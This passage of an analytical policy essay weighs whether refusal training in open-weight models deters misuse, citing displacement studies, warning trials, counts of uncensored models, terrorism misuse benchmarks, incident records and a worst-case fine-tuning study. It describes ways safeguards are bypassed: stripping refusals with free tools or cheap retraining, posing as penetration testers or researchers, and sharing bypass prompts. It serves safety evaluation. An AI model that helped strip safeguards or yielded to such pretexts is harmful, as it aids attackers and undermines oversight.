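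The 26% is the share of checks that found any sign of displacement, not the share of offenders who moved elsewhere. A project that displaced 5% of offenders would count the same as one that displaced 95%. According to a guide by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 13 studies in the same review compared the crime that moved to nearby places with the crime that the project prevented, and the amount that moved tended to be smaller. The barriers therefore did some good on balance, but the guide doesn't give the average share of offenders who gave up.

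Two older reviews also found that displacement was usually limited. In one, 91% of 33 studies found little or none. In the other, most of the 55 studies found some displacement, but 40% found none.

These reviews probably miss some displacement. According to *Appendix A* of the guide, the reviewers looked for evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the original studies had designs too weak to confirm either. Offenders may also move to places without data, according to the guide, or to offences that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. Researchers would likewise miss a refused user who switches to a model on a home computer.

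The guide is more helpful on which offenders look for another opportunity when one is blocked. Career criminals and people who want money are more likely to do so, while people who act on emotion are less likely to once their situation changes. People also prefer targets and methods they already know. In the guide's example, a casual shoplifter probably won't travel to a distant supermarket when the local one improves its security.

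This supports the view that refusals work better against angry messages than against fraud. It also implies that fewer people will give up after a refusal as more learn about models with the refusal training removed. Finding such a model takes effort for someone who has never heard of them, but little for a hobbyist who already has the software and knows what to search for.

### Warnings that a click dismisses

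The most relevant experiments tested a barrier even weaker than a refusal. In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) studied whether warnings discourage people from looking for sexual images of children. For legal and ethical reasons, they substituted a fake pornography site that claimed to show women just over the legal age, and advertised it on a working bodybuilding website they had built. The software randomly sent each person who clicked on the advertisement either straight to the fake site's entrance page or first to a warning, which he could dismiss with one click. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programs, the participants didn't know they were in a study.

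*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* reports a second trial by several of the same researchers, with 528 men. This time the fake site offered free pornography to users who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and one version added an animation of a man being arrested.

The table gives the share of each group that tried to enter. The last column estimates what share of those who would have entered gave up, by comparing each group with the one that saw no warning. For the most effective warning in the first trial, this is (73 − 48) / 73, or 34%.

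| Trial | Message | Tried to enter | Estimated give-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No warning | 73% | |
| First | Least effective warning | 62% | 15% |
| First | Most effective warning (possible illegality) | 48% | 34% |
| Second | No warning | 60% | |
| Second | Text warning | 43% | 28% |
| Second | Text warning with animation | 38% | 37% |

These are the best available estimates of how many people a very weak barrier stops, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random and observed what people did instead of asking them. But each group in the first trial had at most 100 people, so the smallest difference could easily be chance. The researchers also did not follow the participants afterwards, and some who turned back may have gone straight to another site, so the estimates probably overstate how many people gave up for good.

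Fear of the police may also explain part of the effect. The two most effective warnings in the first trial were about illegality and the tracing of internet addresses. A model can refuse a request, but someone running it on his own computer would have no good reason to believe a warning that it will report him.

Much larger studies have examined real searches for abuse material. Pornhub has shown British users a warning after such searches since 2021, and in 2022 it added a chatbot that directs them to a support service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost 82% of about 2.2 million sessions with a warning had only one warning. This doesn't show how many users the warning stopped, because many might have searched only once anyway, and the researchers had no data from before the warnings began. They also couldn't tell whether users went to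 other websites.

*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) had a comparison group, but it compared only two versions of a message shown to people who searched for this material. In February 2025, Google replaced a message that was mostly about reporting illegal material with one about the consequences of looking for it and where to get help. Compared with the old message, the new one reduced further searches for abuse material in the same session by 3.8 percentage points. Both groups saw a message, so this isn't the full effect of showing one. The result suggests that the wording of a refusal could matter, and developers could test this in their own apps with little effort.

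All these users could have feared that a company was watching them. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) describes an experiment on a search engine for Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, so that fear should have been weaker. Over 140 days in 2025, the search engine blocked more than 3 million searches for abuse material and showed a warning with a link to anonymous help. Users clicked the link in about 12% of the warnings. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) found that every message they tested got more clicks than a neutral one, and that a message about harm got the most.

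Clicking on a link doesn't mean someone gave up, and the same person may have clicked many times. Still, these people had gone out of their way to be anonymous and could have used another search engine. So a message can apparently influence some people who have little reason to fear being caught.

### How a stripped copy differs from a second trip to the shop

A pack limit applies to every purchase and an online warning appears at every forbidden search, but someone who keeps a copy of a model with its refusals stripped out avoids all future refusals. Suppose a man has ten harmful ideas a year and each refusal has a 30% chance of making him give up. If he faces a refusal each time, refusals stop three of the ten on average. If he instead gets a stripped copy the first time he persists and keeps it, refusals stop only the ideas he had before then, which average 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.4 of the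 ten.

His give-up rate over the year is therefore about 4% instead of 30%. For someone who has only one harmful idea, it makes no difference that the copy is permanent. The warning trials measured a single decision, so they are a better guide to first-time misusers than to habitual ones. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, a recent Australian study, similarly supports smaller packs as a way to limit impulsive overdoses but predicts little effect on repeated ones.

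The paracetamol research also suggests that refusal training will do little about stripped models people already have. If many people who overdose take whatever is in the house, then someone who downloaded a stripped model months ago to write a crime novel can use it on the night he wants to threaten somebody, and other models' refusals won't slow him down. Refusal training can work as smaller packs do only for people who don't yet have a stripped copy, and that group shrinks as more people download one for harmless reasons.

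Stripped copies are also free to share. A car thief who learns to break a steering lock can teach his friends, but they still have to break the lock on every car. Most of the barriers in the displacement reviews worked this way, so the results overstate how well a barrier would work if one person could remove it for everyone. Copy protection is a better comparison, and it has a poor record. But Biddle and colleagues didn't estimate how many people gave up on getting free films because it was too much trouble.

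Someone running a model at home faces no shopkeeper and has no company logging his requests, so studies of warnings that mention the police are a poor guide to what he will do. The gas studies are more relevant, because people used gas in private and removing it reduced suicides without any threat of punishment. The Tor experiment is also more relevant to private use than the Google and Pornhub studies.

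In another respect, gas is the least suitable comparison. Clarke and Mayhew conclude that people die by suicide when they have access to a method that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. Many of those who would have used gas may have found every alternative repugnant. A stripped copy of a model isn't repugnant, since it behaves like the original except that it complies with requests the original would refuse. Making the gas safe was also more like filtering dangerous material out of a model's pretraining text than like refusal training, because it changed the supply for everyone and householders couldn't change it back.

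Many harmful acts also need further steps after the model answers, and the people who give up after a refusal may be the ones who would never have taken those steps. The suicide studies avoid this problem because they counted deaths, but the warning trials counted only attempts to enter a website. The warning trials are therefore most informative about harms that follow almost immediately from the answer, such as an abusive message that the user only has to send.

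### What give-up rates the evidence can support

None of this research measures how many people abandon a harmful aim after a model refuses them, so any figure is a judgement. For casual misusers in an ordinary app, about 10% to 40% seems reasonable. The warning trials produced estimates of 15% to 37% for a barrier that one click removes. Finding a stripped model takes more effort than a click, which could make the rate for refusals higher. But some people who turned back in the trials probably went elsewhere later, and a refusal usually carries no threat of arrest, so the rate could also be lower.

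The rate could be close to zero for people who run models at home and know where to find copies with the refusals removed. It should also be very low for habitual misusers, who need to bypass them only once.

The gas figures of 52% and 88% are much higher, but they don't justify a higher range for refusals, because nobody could get the old gas back. Commey's baseline requires at least 62% of refused opportunistic misusers to give up, and no study of an easily bypassed barrier supports a rate that high. The invented example of casual misuse used 40%, the top of the range. In that example, refusals are worthwhile if at least one in eight misusers gives up, and most of the range is above that. But the car thefts suggest that the most determined offenders persist, which could raise the threshold.

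## Who misuses open-weight models and whether they use stripped copies

A give-up rate applies only to people who get a refusal, and misusers who already run a stripped copy never get one. The formula for the harm that refusals avoid therefore leaves requests to stripped copies out of N.

The share of requests that go to stripped copies matters about as much as the give-up rate. Suppose the million casual harmful requests in the earlier invented example include some to stripped copies, instead of all going to the released model. If 40% of people give up when refused, refusals cover their assumed cost of $5 million only if at least 31% of the requests go to the released version (312,500 × 0.8 × 0.4 × $50 = $5 million). If 25% give up, at least half of the requests must go to the released version. If only 10% give up, refusals cost more than they save even if nobody uses a stripped copy.

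### Sorting misusers by skill and time

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes potential misusers by six attributes, each with four or five tiers: technical skill, knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang designed the taxonomy for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but the tiers of technical skill fit other kinds of misuse too. The last column of the table is not part of Zhang's taxonomy and was added here.

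| Skill tier | What the person can do | Easiest way to get a stripped model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Type prompts into an existing app | Use a website that runs one |
| Intermediate | Run a model on equipment they control | Download one |
| Advanced | Connect a model to other tools and automate long tasks | Download one |
| Expert | Alter the weights | Download one or make one |
| Pioneer | Invent new methods | Download one or make one |

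Zhang lists removing refusals as an expert-tier skill. That is out of date for many models, because someone in the intermediate tier can now do it with a free tool. Money is rarely an obstacle either, since even Zhang's lowest financial tier goes up to $1,000.

How long someone pursues a harmful aim is a better guide than skill to whether they will meet a refusal. Zhang calls people impulsive if they pursue the aim for less than 24 hours, including any preparation. The man who wants a fake tax office letter is impulsive and has only basic skill, so he meets the refusals of whatever model he is already using. Someone equally unskilled who spends a month on a plan has time to hear about stripped models and find a website that runs one.

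Most terrorists seem to have that much time. Zhang cites American data on 272 terrorism cases, in which about 5% of the perpetrators planned for less than a day and about a fifth for no more than ten days. Refusals that stop only impulsive people would therefore stop very few terrorists.

The taxonomy has no attribute for how badly someone wants to do harm. A skilled programmer who is mildly annoyed with a neighbour may give up after one refusal, while a novice obsessed with revenge may keep trying for weeks. Zhang also notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published descriptions of the misusers they worry about. So outsiders can't tell whom these companies expect refusals to stop.

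### The supply of stripped models

Stripped models are easy to find. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Weidmann's removal tool probably accounts for much of the increase. Its creator says people have used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to the law firm Akerman's summary of a Financial Times investigation.

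*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), the audit that *Decoy Direction Optimization* cites, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak". It found 8,608 repositories, the pages from which people download models, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. The five most popular accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the downloads, and one account, apparently run by an individual, hosted 1,593 of the repositories.

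Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified uncensored models that aren't labeled as such by tracing which models and datasets they were derived from. They found 11,598 uncensored models, counting any model without proper safeguards, including models that never had refusals to remove.

People who can't run a model themselves can use one through a website. Lin and colleagues confirmed that 52 web applications were built on uncensored open-weight models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some offered more than one service. About 29% were free, and the rest sold credits or subscriptions. One role-play service had over 14,000 active users and charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month.

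Other services sell to security professionals. Abliteration, the startup that launched a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, promises in *Build the cyber tooling other models refuse* to help customers analyse malware and write working exploits for authorised tests. 商傳媒 reports that the company's models still won't write sexual material about children or text about self-harm.

Some criminals use uncensored chatbots that others supply. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) describes an uncensored assistant on the dark web that the security company Resecurity first noticed in September 2025. Resecurity says the service quickly became popular with cybercriminals, though the company has a commercial interest in such threats. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* reports on services named after an earlier criminal chatbot. Researchers found that the sellers had adapted Grok and Mixtral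 instead of building their own models. Grok is a closed model, so at least one of these sellers was charging for a way around a hosted model's refusals.

### What the counts can't show

These figures show that stripped models are easy to get. But the figures are a poor measure of how many people use these models, and an even worse measure of how many do harm with them.

Lin and colleagues' *Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted 11,598 repositories of uncensored models, but about three-quarters of them hold compressed versions of other uncensored models, which uploaders make so that the same model will run on different machines. Without these, the total is about 3,000. The paper's search terms included "roleplay", so its count probably includes some models that people made for storytelling and that still refuse many requests.

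Download counts are just as hard to interpret. Hugging Face counts a new download whenever someone loads a model on a new rented server. A programmer who starts a new server every night could produce 365 downloads a year, while a website with 14,000 users might need only one. The 43.1 million downloads also look less alarming beside the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

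Many of the downloads Lin and colleagues counted were of models that nobody had stripped of refusal training. Their average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million. Five of the ten most downloaded models are base models, which have had no refusal training, and they account for about 50 million of those downloads. Students and researchers have used these models for years as a starting point for their own work.

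The uploaders' descriptions suggest that sex is a much more common use than crime. Lin and colleagues matched most of the models to one or more purposes. They found 3,446 for erotic or other adult role-play and 2,411 for sexual content, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity, some of which defenders presumably use. They also searched three criminal forums for the names of uncensored models and found only 32 relevant listings. The search would miss criminals who don't name the model they use.

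Estimates of the number of misusers based on downloads vary widely depending on the assumptions used. If there is one user for every ten of the 43.1 million downloads, and one user in 1,000 has a harmful aim, there are about 4,300 misusers. If there is one user for every three downloads, and one in 20 has a harmful aim, there are about 718,000. The download data give no reason to prefer either figure.

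### How often models refuse would-be terrorists

People who misuse a model as released, with its refusal training intact, won't always be refused. In July 2026 Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, published the pilot of a benchmark for terrorist misuse, described in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The pilot tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with almost 2,500 prompts. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The prompts covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation has identified.

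The models fully refused in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what an attacker could easily find through a web search.

Refusals also depended heavily on the subject. Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only around a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms. Developers seem to have trained refusals mainly for the requests people first associate with terrorism.

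Two of the 27 models were stripped copies, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests and so lowered the average refusal rate. If every model received the same number of prompts, the other 25 fully refused about 61% of them.

That is a rough estimate of q, the share of harmful requests that a released model refuses, but q also depends on what people say about themselves. Models complied 17% of the time when testers stated an openly harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when testers made the same request while claiming to be researchers.

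Lying about one's purpose takes no technical skill and is much quicker than finding a stripped copy. A terrorist with a month to prepare will think of it, but the angry man in the chat app may not, because he is upset and just types what he wants. So refusals will probably stop a larger share of impulsive requests than of planned ones, even when both people use the same released model. The 42% figure also means that the models failed to help genuine researchers more than half the time.

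The two stripped copies are too few to represent stripped models in general. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 20 modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for five unmodified ones. Lin and colleagues found that 84 uncensored models answered 69% of harmful prompts without using any of 227 common refusal phrases, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. Their method would count a reply that refuses and then helps as a refusal, so it probably understates how much both groups helped. Even so, some models with "uncensored" in the name evidently still refuse a fair number of requests, so a casual misuser who downloads one may not get the help they want.

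None of these tests shows who gives up after a refusal, because a program sent the prompts and moved on to the next question whenever the model refused. The tests also can't show how many people make such requests, since the testers decided how many prompts to write on each subject. A model that refuses 57% of a benchmark's prompts may refuse a much higher or lower share of the requests that real terrorists send.

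### Which models misusers have used

Tech Against Terrorism also tracks real incidents. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Those deaths might well have happened without AI. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cautions that it is hard to determine what difference AI made even in well-known cases.

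In most cases where the tool is known, the attacker used an ordinary closed model. SOFX's *Eight of ten AI chatbots assisted teen users planning violent attacks* cites Finnish court records showing that a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to research a stabbing attack. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooter who allegedly planned an attack with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team had recommended alerting the local police, but the company didn't. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) adds the case of a man accused of arson in California.

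Hackers have also misused closed models. According to GNET, a small group of unsophisticated hackers used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. They got past the models' refusals by posing as penetration testers, whom organisations hire to look for weaknesses in their systems.

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who studied Boko Haram in Nigeria through 57 interviews, including interviews with 27 former members. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), both factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, partly to plan attacks. All of these are commercial services. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, but the militants apparently used its hosted service.

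The table sorts the cases by the kind of model involved.

| Case | Tool | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| School stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, 2025 | ChatGPT | Closed |
| Explosion in Las Vegas, 2025 | ChatGPT | Closed |
| Shooting that OpenAI didn't report to local police | ChatGPT (alleged) | Closed |
| Arson in California | ChatGPT (alleged) | Closed |
| Theft of Mexican government records | Claude and ChatGPT | Closed |
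| Bomb thrown onto subway tracks in New York, 2025 | "AI", according to the suspect | Unknown |
| Boko Haram | Six commercial services | Mostly closed; DeepSeek's is a hosted version of an open-weight model |
| Later WormGPT services | Grok and Mixtral | One closed, one open-weight, both adapted by the sellers |
| Original WormGPT | GPT-J (reported) | Open-weight base model, never trained to refuse |
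| Role-play service with reported child abuse scenarios | Two renamed open-weight models | Uncensored |
| Man in a pro-ISIS chat room asking about explosives | An "uncensored" AI, by his own account | Stripped or otherwise uncensored |

The last two rows, though very different, are the clearest evidence here that people misuse uncensored open-weight models. Lin and colleagues identified the role-play service's models from its users' discussions. That service had over 14,000 users and had begun to remove the child abuse scenarios. The man in the chat room told others that he had researched how much explosive it would take to destroy Trump Tower, but nobody has shown that this was true. NPR also describes someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls. Another user recommended Weidmann's tool, but it is unclear whether the first person tried it.

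None of the cases clearly involves someone misusing an unmodified open-weight model on their own computer. Refusal training would have to stop such people without help from filters or account checks. They probably exist, but reporters and police have said little about them.

### Why the cases may mislead

Investigators can identify the use of a hosted chatbot much more easily than the use of a model on a private computer, because the chatbot company has records it can give to the police. Suppose investigators identify the AI tool in half of the cases that involve a hosted chatbot and in one in 20 of those that involve a private model. If misusers used both equally often, the public record would contain ten hosted cases for every private one. There could therefore be a lot of use of stripped models that the table doesn't show.

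Interviews avoid part of this problem because a former fighter can describe using a model even if that use left no records. Juelich's interviewees had the chance to mention stripped models, but the tools reported from the study were all commercial services. The interviewees may not be typical, though, and those who left the group some time ago wouldn't know what it uses now.

Extremists' discussions also suggest that many of them prefer mainstream products. DW reported in July 2026 that researchers had seen extremists exchange prompts, work together to get chatbots to answer, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Free models that rarely refuse are available, so people who pay for one that sometimes does presumably either don't know about the free ones or find them worse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that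 terrorists will keep relying on commercial models and widely available open-source tools.

This could support refusal training, because even people with murderous aims often use whatever popular model is at hand, so many misusers probably do meet refusals. But the refusals often failed, even though the closed models in these cases were also monitored. An open-weight model on a private computer has refusals but no such monitoring. Misusers may also have stayed with closed models because they could get what they wanted from them, in which case better refusals would push some misusers towards stripped copies.

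Members of a group can also share prompts that get past a model's refusals. This gives them much of the benefit of a stripped copy while they keep using the released model, and it would not show up in download counts.

### The missing study of refused users

No study measures what people do after a model refuses a harmful request, except within the same conversation. Kireyev's work on chat logs comes closest, but it has no data on what users did after they left.

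Juelich's account comes closest to showing whether determined groups give up when a model refuses. In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich urges companies to test their safeguards against trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) says the interviews also covered how militants worked around safeguards. This fits a give-up rate near zero for such groups but can't establish one, because a study of militants who adopted AI will tend to miss any who tried it once, met a refusal and lost interest.

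Researchers could measure the rate for casual misusers by asking volunteers to install software that records their chatbot use, searches and downloads. A classifier on each volunteer's computer would identify harmful requests and note whether the model refused, so researchers wouldn't have to read private conversations. For the next month, the software would record whether the person reworded the request, tried another model, looked for a stripped one or did none of these. As in Kireyev's study, the researchers would compare people who were refused with people who happened to get an answer to nearly the same request.

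To estimate a give-up rate of around 30% to within five percentage points, the researchers would need about 320 people whom a model had refused. If one volunteer in 200 were refused during the study, they would have to recruit about 65,000. The estimate would probably be too high, because people behave better when they know someone is recording them, and the worst misusers wouldn't volunteer.

A trial with a decoy chatbot would avoid that problem. Researchers would advertise a free service without telling users that it was an experiment, as others did when they tested warnings on a fake pornography site. The trial would cover only requests for fairly minor harmful content, such as abusive messages and forged letters. The chatbot would respond to each request by randomly either refusing or reporting that its server was busy. Neither group would get the content, so the trial would not help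 anyone do harm, and any difference in what the groups did next would show whether a refusal has more effect than a delay.

Every user would then see an offer of an "uncensored" chatbot. Some would need only one click to accept, while others would have to create an account or start a download of several gigabytes. Each route would end at a page that closed the experiment. The share of people who dropped out on each route would show how much inconvenience deters casual misusers, which the argument about ready-made copies depends on. Because the offer would tell users that such models exist, the trial would understate how many people give up when they have to find that out themselves.

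## How the value of refusals changes as open-weight models become more capable

Most recorded misuse involves closed models, but open-weight models can do much the same things a few months later. As open-weight models improve, a refusal that makes someone give up prevents more harm, but anyone who gets past the refusals can do more damage. That damage will probably grow much faster than the harm refusals prevent.

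### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two open-weight models with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. Open-weight models had trailed closed models by six to ten months through most of 2025.

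AISI warns that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking skill that closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's later results suggest they might. Moonshot launched the model in October, four to five months after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, and it matched Mythos 5 on three test networks.

Defenders can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to prepare, because the developers of closed models can watch for attackers and ban them. But a bank that needs a year to replace an old system won't finish before attackers can download an equally capable model.

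Attackers can also use open-weight models cheaply. AISI estimates that, at the developers' list prices, one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. It occasionally refused a short task, but the testers only had to ask again a few times to get it to comply.

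*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a stronger model, which Moonshot released in July. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models.

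An attacker can try again after failing, so the overall chance of success can be higher than one in ten. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). However, early failures might alert a real company. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave the model its initial access to the network. The result therefore applies to small, poorly defended networks.

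K3 was much weaker at building exploits. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. K3 may therefore refuse almost no harmful hacking requests, which would give an attacker little reason to look for a copy with its refusal training removed.

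The hardware needed to run K3 is a larger obstacle than its refusals. Moonshot published the weights on July 27, a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. Few people own a machine that can run a model of that size, but others can rent one or use a hosting service.

Removing a large model's refusals also remains cheap. In April 2026, Yong and colleagues evaluated Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. According to a summary in Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, K2.5 refused fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons than GPT 5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 did. About $500 of further training removed its safeguards while preserving nearly all of its capabilities. In 2023, removing refusals from a much smaller and weaker model cost just under $200. The cost has therefore risen far less than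 the capability an attacker gets.

### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference between the dangerous help a model gives as released and the help it gives once someone strips its refusals. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* estimates dangerous help by multiplying two scores. One is accuracy, the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly. The other is compliance, which measures how readily it helps with openly dangerous requests. If stripping leaves accuracy unchanged, the gap is

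accuracy × (compliance when stripped − compliance as released)

Suppose that stripping raises compliance from 10% to 90% in both a small and a large model. If the small model answers 45% of the questions correctly, its gap is 36 percentage points. If the large model answers 80% correctly, its gap is 64 points, although its refusals are no easier to remove. (These numbers are invented.)

In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that the gap in dangerous capability between models with and without their safeguards widened with model size. They tested five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The gap widened because larger models answered more biology questions correctly and the versions without safeguards complied with dangerous requests at high rates.

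The measure is crude. A model that knew nothing would get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing, so a copy of it with refusals removed would appear somewhat dangerous if it always complied. Answering factual questions is also much easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. The researchers would have preferred realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers. Still, refusals plausibly hide more in models that know more.

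A wide gap between the dangerous help a model gives with its refusals intact and with them removed partly reflects well on refusal training, because it means that default users and casual misusers can't easily get a lot of dangerous help. The gap is also the extra help that someone gains by using a stripped copy.

A model with a narrow gap can still be unsafe. GLM 5.3 never refused in one test of exploiting software flaws, so its gap on that test would be about zero. A developer could also eliminate the gap by never training the model to refuse. When deciding whether to publish a model, a developer needs to know how much help it gives once its refusals are removed, and how that compares with what people can already get elsewhere.

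### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure this before it published gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss further, as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

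They trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then tried to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

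They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall in both subjects, although it scored one point higher on one biology test. It was generally the best open-weight model at biology, but by a small margin. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it was about as good as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological help available from open-weight models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

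Refusals can make the released version's test scores misleading. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them, but after the additional training it did better than human experts. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which may be a better measure of whether it could help someone in a laboratory.

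The comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give the other open-weight models the same dangerous training. The result is also specific to 2025. A model that adds little to what is available one year could have added a lot the year before, so a developer has to repeat the comparison for each release.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it carried out five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI told METR it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss compared with other models, but not how close it came to the level OpenAI considers dangerous.

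In its review, METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it didn't consider whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account and had one reference removed, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker also leave out the possibility that someone else improves the model first. In METR's example, a biology start-up with more resources than the imagined attacker retrains the model for its own work and publishes the result. The start-up means no harm, but it would have done the expensive part of an attacker's work. A developer can't fully test for this before release because the improved versions don't exist yet.

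### The deterrence formula with a more capable model

The table uses the formula for the harm that refusals avoid, N × q × g × h, to compare the earlier invented example with a weaker and a stronger model, whose numbers are also invented. In all three cases, casual misusers make a million harmful requests a year, of which the model refuses 80%, and determined actors make 50, of which it refuses 90%. As the model improves, the average harm of a success (h) rises, and the give-up rate (g) falls because switching to another model gets easier.

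| | Weaker model | Earlier example | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Casual misusers** | | | |
| Average harm of a success | $20 | $50 | $250 |
| Give-up rate | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Harm avoided | $8 million | $16 million | $40 million |
| Harm remaining | $12 million | $34 million | $210 million |
| **Determined actors** | | | |
| Average harm of a success | $100,000 | $10 million | $200 million |
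| Give-up rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Harm avoided | $45,000 | $4.5 million | $9 million |
| Harm remaining | $5 million | $495.5 million | $9,991 million |
| **Share of all harm avoided** | 32% | 3.7% | 0.5% |

Refusals prevent five times as much casual harm in the stronger model as in the weaker one, even though the give-up rate has fallen by more than half. But they prevent a much smaller share of the total harm, because determined actors now cause nearly all of it and hardly any of them give up. Wallace and colleagues similarly expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations.

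Refusals won't necessarily prevent more harm from casual misusers. In the example, h grows fivefold between the middle and right-hand columns, so the harm avoided increases only if the give-up rate stays above 8%. If half the casual requests moved to stripped copies, refusals on the stronger model would prevent $20 million of casual harm instead of $40 million.

A mistaken refusal would also cost the user more if the model could have done a day's work for them. If refusals cost legitimate users $25 million a year instead of the earlier $5 million, they would still be justified if deterring casual misuse were worth $40 million a year, but not if it were worth $20 million.

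More capable models may also let casual misusers do much more serious harm. An angry former employee who once could have got only an abusive email from a model might ask an agent to break into the firm's network. A refusal could prevent the break-in, because the former employee may not be motivated enough to look for a copy of the model with its refusals removed. This is a good reason for Moonshot to train K3's successors to refuse plainly malicious hacking requests. But at the stronger model's rates, refusals would stop only 16% of casual requests (0.8 × 0.2), far too few to make a dangerous model safe to publish.

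### Agents that make refusals easier to get around

Capable agents could help people remove refusals. Jack Clark's *Import AI 465* describes two demonstrations of Kimi K3 published by Moonshot. K3 wrote a compiler for graphics chips that matched or outperformed established tools in the supported tests. It also spent a 48-hour session designing a chip to run a small model, without human help. Removing refusals with an existing tool is probably much easier than either task, though there seems to be no published measurement of how often agents succeed at it.

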